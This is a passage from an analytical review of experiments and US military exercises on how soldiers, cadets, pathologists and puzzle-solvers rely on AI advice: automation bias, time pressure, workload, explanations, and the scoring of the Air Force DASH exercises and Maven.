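For the same reason, it is hard to say whether the participants were wrong to be wary. They were wrong if the software was at least as accurate as the analysts. But if the software made more errors, or if its errors were harder to spot, soldiers were right to want better evidence before a strike that would kill many civilians.

The effect of added detail can also be interpreted in more than one way. The researchers say that features which explained the software's output led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations. Details can do this if they show a soldier that one target file rests on three independent sources and another on a single phone call. But a few plausible details could also make a bad proposal more persuasive, and either effect would close the gap between machine and analyst. A reader's comment beneath Schneier's post suggests that only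 the second experiment supplied the extra information, as three pieces of source data for each strike. If so, the comparison is between separate experiments, and the gap may have closed partly because the participants differed.

According to the same commenter, men, people with conservative views and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy gave more approvals. If that is right, reviewers differ partly because of how they feel about the people affected, and better software would not remove that variation. Participants who know that researchers are watching may also take more care than they would at work.

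### Labels on a film

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and co-authors asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play the gunner of a remote weapon, protecting colleagues at a checkpoint 500 metres away. In the experiment, run in August and September 2024, each cadet watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near the colleagues. The cadets could fire by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only after "positive identification of hostile intent". The researchers warned them that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

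The stranger held a rifle or a camera in one series of films, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some films were unlabelled, while others had boxes and labels identifying the objects on the screen, imitating commercial recognition software. Some of these labels were wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the rules of engagement and the laws of war.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. In the first series, the cadets' accuracy depended heavily on what the stranger was holding. If the published estimates are read as an ordinary logistic model, with the other features at their averages, cadets who saw the sharper film decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when he had a rifle and only about 29 per cent when he had a camera. For the blurred version, the figures were about 82 and 14 per cent. On that reading, most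 of the cadets shot a man with a camera, and correct labels did not prevent this. In the second series, cadets were right about 95 per cent of the time, so labels could have improved their decisions only slightly.

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that there was no effect, especially with 81 people. For the sharper film in the first series, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that they could have raised a 70 per cent chance of the right decision to about 78 per cent, or lowered it to about 61. Either change would matter to an army. The margins for most of the other films are even wider.

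Dobos and colleagues offer several explanations. They had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, so some may have chosen to ignore them. People also tend to trust their own eyes over information from a device, and to prefer a familiar method to a new one even when they accept that the new one works. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because every cadet received the same warning. A simpler explanation may be that a label such as "camera" identifies an object, while the cadet has to judge what its owner intends. A cadet who has already decided that the stranger is a threat may not read the label at all.

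### Why the results differ

| Participants | What they judged | How the advice reached them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians in nine countries | A partly hidden aircraft, seen for 7 or 10 seconds | After their own answer, from an AI or an analyst | Switching rose and then fell with knowledge of AI |
| West Point cadets | The same | The same | Followed wrong advice less than half as often as matched civilians |
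| Israeli military personnel | Intelligence for a proposed strike | As the basis for the decision, from an AI or an analyst | Less willing to approve on the AI's word, until they had more detail |
| Australian officer cadets | A person on film, for about 20 seconds | As labels on the picture, with a warning that they could be wrong | No detectable effect |

The results conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. The Israeli researchers compared a machine with human analysts, the Australians compared labels with no labels, and the Americans compared participants' first answers with their final ones. One soldier could produce all three results without contradicting himself. He might prefer an analyst's report to a program's, ignore boxes on a film he can see clearly, and keep his first answer about an aircraft unless he had been guessing.

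These experiments also fit the idea that people take advice when they feel unsure. In the nine-country survey, participants who got every practice picture right later followed algorithms less often than those who got none right. The difference ranged from 18 per cent to more than 25 per cent. Everyone changed their answers more often on the harder pictures. The West Point cadets were good at the task and seldom changed their answers, while the Australian cadets relied on the film they were shown.

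The Australians also show that a person who consults the machine only when in doubt will miss its help when he is confidently wrong. If they did shoot most of the men with cameras, they needed help badly and took none, presumably because they felt sure of what they had seen. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to his accuracy. The officer at the farm has the same problem if she is certain that she is looking at a launcher.

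The description of the adviser had some influence on whose advice people followed. Civilians were more likely to follow a human analyst than an algorithm when they read that the adviser was well tested, but more likely to follow the algorithm when they read that the adviser was still in testing. They may have assumed that even an unfinished program is better than a trainee. Changing one sentence can therefore change whether an experiment finds a preference for people or for machines. It would be unwise to conclude from the Israeli result that soldiers are generally averse to algorithms, or from Holbrook's that people generally obey robots.

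Shereshevsky attributes the Israeli result to high stakes, since earlier research suggests that people are reluctant to rely on machines when a mistake would be serious. The effect of collateral damage in his own experiments supports this explanation. The reversals in Holbrook's experiments count against it, because participants were deciding whether to kill. High stakes could explain both sets of results if they make people want better evidence and turn to whatever source seems to offer it. An Israeli soldier given little evidence by a program could refuse the strike and wait. A person who must choose immediately between two answers, and is unsure of both, can turn only to the robot. This way of reconciling the results is an untested guess, but a researcher could test it by adding a third button that requests more information.

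The effect of time pressure is the hardest to judge. In the aircraft experiments, the limit of 7 or 10 seconds applied to the first identification, before any advice arrived. The limit also changed together with the picture quality, so it is unclear how much of the extra switching on harder pictures came from haste. Separating the two effects would require experiments that vary only the deadline.

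### What a twelve-minute survey leaves out

The typical West Point cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes. Cadets received, on average, about two pieces of wrong advice from an AI. They had no chance to find out whether the algorithm was any good, so their trust in it depended on one sentence about it and on what they already believed about AI.

An officer who has used the same software for six weeks has seen it label several thousand vehicles. If nineteen in twenty labels were right, or seemed right because nobody reported the errors, she has a good reason to stop checking every one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Experiments in which half of the advice is wrong may therefore underestimate how much wrong advice an experienced user would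 accept. They could also overestimate it, since she may have learned that the software is poor at identifying farm vehicles, which no participant in a survey could learn.

The experiments also did not keep participants awake or compare rested people with exhausted ones. A tired officer might follow the software because checking it takes effort, or reject it because she has stopped reading the details.

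The participants also did not have to answer for rejecting the machine's advice. At a headquarters, an officer who rejects a nomination may have to explain to her commander why a launcher escaped, while an officer who approves one can cite the software's recommendation. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would be the fault of the commanders who wrote the procedures, and a test of individual officers would not reveal the problem. They suggest experiments with whole teams. Surveys that 22-year-old cadets complete alone are a poor substitute for testing a lieutenant under a colonel's supervision.

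The experiments also do not test for errors of omission. Every picture in the aircraft experiments showed an aircraft, and every Australian film showed a stranger, so participants always knew there was something to judge. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect such errors.

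## Experiments on time limits, workload and the design of advice

To find out whether time pressure makes officers rely more on software, an experimenter has to shorten their deadlines and change nothing else. Testing the effect of when advice appears, how many screens an officer watches or how the software's advice is explained also requires changing only that factor. Such controlled experiments are uncommon, and the best-controlled recent ones tested pathologists and people solving puzzles rather than officers.

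### A label that appears at once or a second late

Dstl, the British defence laboratory, funded Baker and colleagues' virtual-reality drone search. Seventeen people, aged 24 on average, wore a headset and looked down on a dark landscape from a drone flying at 25 metres. Objects came past one at a time, each under a marker that turned red if the software classed the object as a target and blue if it did not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button for target or non-target. In some blocks the colour appeared instantly and was right 78 per cent of the time, while in others it appeared after a delay of 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 per cent of the time.

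| | Instant label, 78% right | Delayed label, 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy when the label was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants' accuracy when the label was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Right labels spoiled, per 100 objects | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong labels corrected, per 100 objects | 11 | 6 |
| Participants' overall accuracy | 79% | 87% |

The last three rows follow from the first two, if the software erred as often as its programmers intended. They show that teams did not do better when people caught a larger share of the errors. People with the delayed label would have done better if they had accepted the software's label every time, because they made nine right labels wrong and corrected only six wrong ones.

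Baker and colleagues describe the effect of wrong instant labels as "blind compliance", which is too strong. Participants chose between two possible answers and got half of the wrongly labelled objects right, whereas blind compliance would have made them get every one wrong. The wrong labels still made participants much less accurate, since the same people were right 87 per cent of the time when the instant label was correct.

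The delay seems to have helped people resist wrong labels, even though the delayed software was more accurate and so gave them more reason to follow it. But a participant who pressed the button within the first second may never have seen the delayed colour. The conditions may also have differed in other ways, since the paper describes every block as dark in one passage and describes easy and hard blocks as alternating in another.

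A computer produced the team results by combining the participants' recorded answers. Simulated teams of eight scored perfectly when the delayed label was wrong, which is odd because eight independent people who are each right 61 per cent of the time would reach only about 73 per cent by majority vote. The difference may come from how the researchers weighted answers by response time, or from people who missed the deadline, who count as wrong individually but may not lower a team's score. At a 10 per cent error rate, only about 15 of the 150 objects have wrong labels, and simulating millions of team decisions does not increase that number.

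Participants also wore electrode caps. The researchers trained a program to use a person's brain activity in the first 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared to tell whether she was looking at a target. They hoped to detect what she had seen before the label changed her answer. Adding these readings to the votes raised teams of eight with wrong instant labels from 74 to 82 per cent, and teams of four with wrong delayed labels from 86 to 93 per cent. However, the program also searched for the part of each session and the response speeds that let it read each person best, so the results may overstate the benefit. The researchers did this analysis after the experiment, so no team has yet used the readings to make a decision.

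### Ten seconds for a tumour sample

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, came closer to varying only the time limit. They asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The staff did this alone and then, two weeks later, with a real recognition program that was accurate on about half of the images and far off on many others. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

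The program helped on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To count automation bias, the researchers used the threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. They counted cases in which an expert's unaided estimate was on the right side of the threshold and the expert then followed the program to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), 19 with the countdown and 19 without. In those cases, the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

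The claim that haste makes automation bias more severe rests mainly on that last comparison, which is weak evidence because the cases were so few and the errors so scattered. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 4 points in the opposite direction to 21 points in the direction claimed. There is stronger evidence that haste increases reliance on the program. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the program and 1 means adopting its figure, reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, an increase that chance would seldom produce. If an expert first thought 20 per cent and the program said 60, that increase would move her final answer from about 39 to about 42.

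The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the program was right. Nobody made both sets of estimates unaided, so some of the 38 reversals may have come from experts who would have changed their minds over the two weeks anyway.

In the same count, experts followed the program from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side in 29 cases. Experts who crossed the threshold with the program were therefore wrong more often than right, although its help made estimates more accurate on average. An officer who must approve or reject a strike also works at a threshold. Her headquarters could be pleased with software that improves her average estimate of the number of people in a farmhouse, even though it makes her wrong more often about whether the rules allow the strike.

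### Thirty seconds for a puzzle

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments from the Wharton School in which a total of 1,372 people solved short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting one, each with a short, confident explanation.

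In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm, because many of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Participants without a chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71 per cent when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points compared with having no chatbot.

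In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had unlimited time. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, Gupta (2026) writes that the time limit "roughly tripled the odds" of people accepting a chatbot's wrong answer instead of rejecting it. He uses this to argue that haste makes military reviewers ratify what the machine proposes.

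The time limit barely changed the share of people who followed the chatbot when it was wrong. In the second experiment, the share was 74.6 per cent without the limit and 72.3 per cent with it. The odds ratio of 3.19 in the paper comes from an analysis of all three experiments that leaves out everyone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but gave a different wrong one.

| When the chatbot was wrong and people had consulted it | No time pressure (approximate) | 30 seconds |
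|---|---|---|
| Adopted its answer | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and solved the puzzle | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and still failed | 6% | 14% |

The odds of adopting the answer rather than correcting it are 76 to 18 in one column and 80 to 6 in the other, roughly a threefold rise. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the data only just rule out no effect. The deadline mostly took away the time to work out a better answer. The officer reviewing a nomination doesn't need a better answer, because she can reject the truck without knowing what it is, so the threefold figure is a poor guide to her behaviour.

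The deadline also made people follow the chatbot's correct advice less often, in 67 per cent of cases instead of 80. Rosbach and colleagues cite the same disagreement in earlier research. Time pressure increased reliance on automation in a 2008 study and reduced it in a 2022 study. The prediction that shorter deadlines make people agree with software more often therefore has mixed support.

One possible reason, which none of these experiments tested, is the effort needed to get the advice. Shaw and Nave's participants had to type a question and read a reply while being timed, but the pathologists could already see the program's figure. The officer's situation is closer to the pathologists' because the label is already on her screen.

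### From students and pathologists to officers

An army can use these results to decide which effects to look for in its own trials, but it should not assume that the percentages will be the same. The puzzle-solvers were in an unusually bad position because the chatbot made exactly the errors that people make unaided. A good decoy might put an officer in the same position by fooling both her and the AI, but a camera fault that distorts one image would not if she could see the distortion.

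The pathologists are closer to her in skill. Those with more experience relied on the program slightly less, by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each step up in a four-step measure of years worked. But only two of them had less than five years' experience, and experience was not randomly assigned. Also, unlike some military targets, tumours are not deliberately camouflaged.

The deadlines differ in kind as well as in length. Rosbach and colleagues point out that clinicians usually feel pressed by the number of cases waiting rather than by a countdown. The same is true of a headquarters with a long list of nominations. An officer with a queue can spend less time on one truck and more on another, which a ten-second timer prevents.

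Ambulance crews may be a better comparison than either group, since they act on partial information in dangerous places. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency clinicians, who worried that AI would disrupt the shared understanding of events their teams rely on. The paper also describes a simulated heart emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, memory of the case and overall performance got worse. If officers react similarly, they may still complete the approval form correctly after they have stopped noticing details that do not fit.

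### How many machines one person can watch

Commanders would like one operator to supervise several drones. A common way to estimate how many is

machines per operator = (time a machine can run unattended ÷ time each visit takes) + 1

If a drone can search alone for ten minutes and each visit from its operator takes two, one operator can look after six drones. If she needs another minute per visit to remember what that drone was doing, she can look after only four. Better software lets a drone run alone for longer, which raises the calculated number of drones per operator. But she has also been away for longer when the drone needs her, so catching up is likely to take more time.

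The timings in Baker and colleagues' experiment show how misleading this estimate can be. Their participants met an object every 9.6 seconds and had 2.5 seconds to answer, so the formula gives a limit of nearly four feeds per person. But with three feeds whose timings are unrelated, about three objects in four would overlap with an object on another screen. Even with a single feed and no need to fly the drone, the participants were right only 79 or 87 per cent of the time.

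A ratio of drones to operators therefore means little unless it is reported with the operators' accuracy at that ratio and their peak workload. One person might supervise ten drones on a fixed patrol, but two drones that each find a possible launcher in the same minute could need two people.

Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have mostly linked automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, to multitasking, but have also found it in people with a single task. They suspect that the difficulty of checking the output matters too. If an officer needs three minutes to confirm what is under netting, taking away her second drone feed will only partly solve the problem.

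In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO and Delft University of Technology, cite evidence that teams may report a lower workload than individuals because they can divide tasks. They warn that time pressure can still overload one member while others have spare capacity. Averaging workload across the headquarters would hide this imbalance.

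### Remedies and their costs

Designers have proposed many ways to help people tell good advice from bad. A method that makes an officer reject more wrong nominations may also make her reject more correct ones, and most methods take up some of her four minutes.

| Remedy | How it should work | Best measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the advice | She forms a view that the software has not influenced | No clean comparison in these experiments | An unaided look at every case; people may cling to a wrong first answer |
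| Delayed advice | She gathers some evidence before the label appears | Baker and colleagues: 61% right against wrong labels, up from 50% | 0.9 to 1.6 of the 2.5 seconds available |
| Explanations | She can check the software's reasons | No reliable average gain; perhaps some with feedback | Reading time; more wrong advice followed if the reasons only persuade |
| Displayed confidence | She spends her time on doubtful labels | No reliable average gain | Less scrutiny of confident mistakes |
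| Prompts that force a check | They interrupt routine approval | None reported by Neerincx and colleagues, who recommend them | Seconds on every case |
| Task load that adapts to her | Machines take routine work when she is busy | A gain in efficiency in a command-and-control setting | Time to catch up afterwards |
| Practice with known machine errors | She learns when the software fails | Shaw and Nave: 42% of wrong advice rejected, up from 20%, with feedback and pay | Hours of training |

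Having users answer before they see the AI's advice adds a lot of work in a busy headquarters, since an extra 30 seconds on each of 1,000 nominations comes to more than eight hours. The clinicians in the studies that Campagner and colleagues re-examined answered first, and where the AI was stronger than they were, they lost most by rejecting its correct advice. The procedure may therefore suit teams whose software is no better than its users but harm teams whose software is much better.

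Delaying the advice is less demanding because the officer does not have to commit herself. In the drift-diffusion model, an early label gives one answer a head start, while a late one is weighed against evidence she has already gathered. Time after the advice also seems to matter. Hou and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people relied on AI more if they had little time to look beforehand, and followed it less blindly if they had enough time to evaluate it afterwards. The delay in the drone experiment took up between a third and two-thirds of the available time. For the officer, who has four minutes, that would be about one and a half to two and a half minutes, which might leave her too little time to ring the village analyst.

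Displayed confidence may be more useful for deciding how an officer spends her time than for persuading her. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 nominations have high scores and include 12 errors, while the other 400 include 88. If reviewers check only the 400, the same staff can spend 12.5 minutes on each instead of 5. But the 12 errors among the high-scoring nominations then go unchecked, and an enemy whose decoys earn high scores can add to them.

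An officer's own confidence is a weaker guide. In the first Wharton experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong. The pathologists who felt most confident while using their program also relied on it most. An officer's stated confidence may therefore partly reflect how much the software has reassured her.

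### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

An explanation helps an officer tell right advice from wrong only if it looks different when the software is wrong. Suppose the software highlights the long shape under the netting and adds "consistent with launch tubes". It would do the same for a lorry carrying pipes. The explanation is equally convincing in both cases, so it should not change her mind about either, but it may well make her more willing to approve both.

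In signal detection terms, such an explanation lowers her criterion without changing her sensitivity. The sharper reviewer in the example of 1,000 nominations approves 95 per cent of the right ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. If persuasive explanations lead her to approve 98 per cent of the right ones with the same sensitivity, she will also approve about 66 per cent of the wrong ones. That means she approves 27 more launchers and 16 more farm lorries. In a survey, she would probably report more trust in the software, and her commander might see this as an improvement.

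The Wharton chatbot explained its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones, and people mostly accepted both. The pathologists could see which cells the program had detected, along with examples meant to explain its reasoning, but some still followed its advice and ended up on the wrong side of the threshold. Neither experiment included a version without explanations, so they can't show how much the explanations influenced people's decisions.

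A more useful explanation gives the officer something to check. "Radio signal last heard 62 minutes ago, moving north" could lead her to reject the farm lorry, but would give her less reason to reject a launcher whose signal was still coming from the farm. The extra detail in the Israeli targeting experiments might have worked this way, or it might simply have made the advice more persuasive.

### Checks, shared work and practice

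The same test applies to prompts. Neerincx and colleagues want software that encourages operators to question its output, look for inconsistencies and consider other interpretations. They base this on a literature review and expert workshops, and report no new experiment. A box marked "I have checked this target" takes a second or two to tick, and an officer who ticks it hundreds of times a day will probably stop reading it. Answering a prompt about when the radio signal stopped takes longer, perhaps 15 seconds, or about four hours over 1,000 nominations. But to answer it, the officer has to look at a fact that distinguishes launchers from lorries.

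Neerincx and colleagues cite a 2010 study of adaptive task load by de Greef and co-authors, which found significant efficiency gains in a real command-and-control setting when automation took on more work as demands rose. Greater efficiency does not imply greater accuracy. If the software takes over the most when the officer is busiest, it does so when she is least able to notice its mistakes. A headquarters could limit this danger by having the software take over her routine reports and map updates during a rush, while she continues to handle the nominations.

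Of the seven remedies, practice has the best evidence, though the experiment combined it with money. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people solved the puzzles. About half of them were told after each puzzle whether they had been right, and were paid 20 cents for a correct answer, plus entry into a lottery. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent in the other group, and followed its right answers slightly more often, 92 per cent against 88. They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of all advice. If following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.2, against about 0.3 in the other group.

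The experiment cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of the payment. Some of the gain probably came from effort, since the paid group also did better without the chatbot, solving a puzzle 64 per cent of the time against 42 per cent. Even with both feedback and payment, people adopted more than half of the wrong answers they received.

The Wharton participants could also easily learn that the chatbot was unreliable, because it was wrong about half the time. Each had access to it on six puzzles, so they could see about three errors within minutes. An officer whose software is wrong in one case in ten would need 30 cases to see three errors, which would take two and a half hours at five minutes each. If it is wrong in one case in a hundred, she would need 25 hours. Trainers can save most of that time by choosing cases they know the software got wrong, such as images where it mistook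 pipes for launch tubes. But after a day of such cases, an officer may return to work expecting too many errors and reject real launchers, so she should finish her training on cases that contain errors at the software's normal rate.

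## Military exercises that compare teams with and without AI

Most laboratory experiments test people working alone at a screen for a few minutes, while a military exercise can put a whole crew through a simulated battle in which new problems arrive before the crew has finished the old ones. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of such exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers spend a week or two in Las Vegas building planning tools, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft from radar screens, test them in simulated combat. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* reports that the Air Force held three events in 2025 and planned three more for 2026, starting in May.

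### From single decisions to whole plans

In DASH 1, the software had to work out which actions toward something on the battlefield, such as attacking or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. Four companies and a military coding team built tools to do this. Henley (2025), who works in an Air Force public affairs office, wrote the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. With the software, their average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, and the colonel in charge said its errors were "on par with human error".

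DASH 2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best weapon for a target. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports that the AI software answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews without it. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Major General Robert Claude gave reporters different figures. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. But not all of the software's plans would have worked. He described the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

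Breaking Defense calculated from his figures that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. It finished its whole set of plans 120 times faster than the staff finished theirs. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in a statement published by DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. These figures may all be correct measures of different quantities, but none appears to include the time a crew needs to check the software's proposals.

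In DASH 3, held in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce complete courses of action, such as a bomber's route together with its refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance support. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The best program scored 97 per cent, and the software was up to 90 per cent faster.

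In May 2026 the Air Force linked all three functions in an event called MASH. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026), one captain says that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool they could do five or six. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports only "initial trends" from Ohlund, whose staff were still analysing the data. In another DASH, in July 2026, the rules of engagement changed during play. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes runs with and without the companies' tools but gives no results for speed, options or errors.

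| Event | Crew alone | Software alone | Crew with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1: possible actions | Baseline, no figures | 3 times as many valid solutions; errors "on par" | Decisions 7 times faster |
| DASH 2: weapon for a target | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds; accuracy "on par" | No figures |
| DASH 3: full courses of action | 19 minutes; 48% valid | Under a minute; best program 97% valid | No figures |
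| MASH: all three in sequence | About an hour per tasking (one captain) | No figures | 5 or 6 taskings in that time (same captain) |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figures | No figures | No figures |

None of these accounts gives the number of crews. The last column is also nearly empty, although the Department of War writes that the DASH 2 demonstrations compared crews with and without the software. The 97 per cent in DASH 3 is the score of a program working alone. Without a score for crews who used that program, nobody can tell whether they improved or worsened its plans.

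### How fair the scoring was

The Air Force has not explained who judged the plans in 2025, what made a plan valid, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. In MASH, the operators served as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them. Although this arrangement helps developers improve a tool, it is a poor way to grade one, because an operator who has spent a week suggesting changes may be inclined to like the result.

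The most detailed account of DASH 3's scoring comes from Ohlund, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The crews who scored 48 per cent were working partly outside their own jobs. Most had trained only for air operations, but Ohlund deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems that combined air, sea, space and cyber operations, and put them under pressure to finish within an hour. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they normally work with.

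Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers. But the company behind the best program had reworked every spreadsheet and converted the text into a form its software could use, while the crews had to rely on memory and often forgot or mixed up details. A fairer test would have given the crews the cleaned-up tables too, perhaps with a search box, and might have shown that much of the gain came from better-organized data.

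The exercise also compared the best of several programs with crews in general, so luck may have raised the winning program's score. If seven equally good programs each produced 30 plans, with an 85 per cent chance of getting each one right, the top score would average about 93 per cent. Luck of this size cannot explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but it could decide a closer contest. Henley does not give scores for the other programs or for the best crew.

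In DASH 1, the crews did the unaided run first, so they had practised by the time they got the software. The scenarios with and without it were "similar but not identical", and even small differences between scenarios can affect results. For *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) built three ship-watching scenarios with identical rules and timing, and varied the order in which people did them. Average accuracy without AI still ranged from 77 to 85 per cent across the scenarios. A difference of that size would not produce a sevenfold gain in speed, but it could easily hide a change in the error rate.

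Equal error rates are less reassuring when one side produces thirty times as many plans, because it also produces thirty times as many wrong ones. One DASH 2 program made valid recommendations only 70 per cent of the time, though the Department of War says that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90. If a program with a 70 per cent rate produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, a crew would get 300 options per problem, 90 of them wrong, and would need 50 minutes to read them all at ten seconds each. In practice the software ranks its options and the crew looks at the first few, so the important measure is how often the plan they choose is valid, which the Air Force has not published.

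The same gap makes the crews' 48 per cent hard to interpret. If a crew drafts three plans, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being valid, it has an 86 per cent chance of having at least one valid plan. The extra plans help only if the crew can tell which are valid, because a crew that picks at random still has a 48 per cent chance of choosing a valid one.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps and got each one right 97 per cent of the time, 67 per cent of plans would be free of mistakes, assuming errors were independent and nobody corrected them. MASH gave the Air Force a chance to measure how errors build up across three linked tools, but the Air Force has not published an error rate for it.

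The exercises left out some of the hardest parts of the job. The organisers put the DASH 3 crews under stress, but no published account of any event mentions sleep-deprived crews, an enemy feeding false data to the sensors, or faulty advice that the organisers had planted to see who would catch it. Weather entered DASH 3 only through a human controller's announcements, for example that a storm had closed an airfield. Ohlund told Henley that weather was not a primary focus, but SIGNAL Media reports that it was a key focus. The role of weather matters because Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH 2 was about weather.

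### Twenty people instead of two thousand

During its Scarlet Dragon exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps to identify targets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a history of that work, *Building the Tech Coalition*. Kahn and colleagues cite its author, Probasco (2024), for the widely repeated claim that 20 people using Maven performed comparably to the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which needed more than 2,000 support staff.

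The claim is about how many people it took to do a comparable amount of targeting. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the CSET report's description of the Iraq cell as "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history". Neither Army Times nor Kahn and colleagues mention accuracy, meaning how often either group picked the right target. Press reports of separate tests say that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the corps. Those tests measured the software and the analysts separately, not how well the 20 people did with Maven's help.

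Kahn and colleagues also write that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. This figure may come from the staffing ratio, which is also 100 (2,000 divided by 20), and not from a separate measurement of time.

The Iraq cell handled real targets in a war, with the sensors and networks of 2003, while the corps developed its methods in exercises, where the organisers know which targets are present. It is also unclear whether the 20 people include the engineers who maintain the software or the analysts elsewhere who prepare its data, so some of the other 1,980 jobs may have been moved rather than eliminated.

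The saving may still be real, because sharing data automatically must remove much copying and telephoning, and a staff of 20 is easier to move and hide than one of 2,000. But Army Times also reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Maven's performance in combat is even harder to judge, because the Pentagon and Palantir, which supplies Maven, declined to comment on how it performed in the war with Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

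### Measuring workload, awareness and trust

To judge whether 72 seconds is enough, an army has to measure its staff's workload as well as their speed. The usual tool is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each from 0 to 100. Schulze and colleagues left out physical demand and added up the other five. Someone who gives 80 for mental demand, 90 for time pressure, 70 for effort, 40 for frustration and 30 for performance (where a higher number means worse performance) has a workload of 310 out of 500.

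People use such scales very differently. The 35 participants, mostly students, sorted 30 vessels into friendly, uncertain and suspect in each 12-minute scenario. Their totals ranged from 101 to 432 for much the same work, while removing a printed summary of the rules raised the average by only 19 points. If one crew has software and a different crew does not, the difference in their scores could therefore be due more to the people than to the software. It is better to compare each person's scores with and without the software. A single total at the end also hides the worst five minutes, which may be when the mistakes happen.

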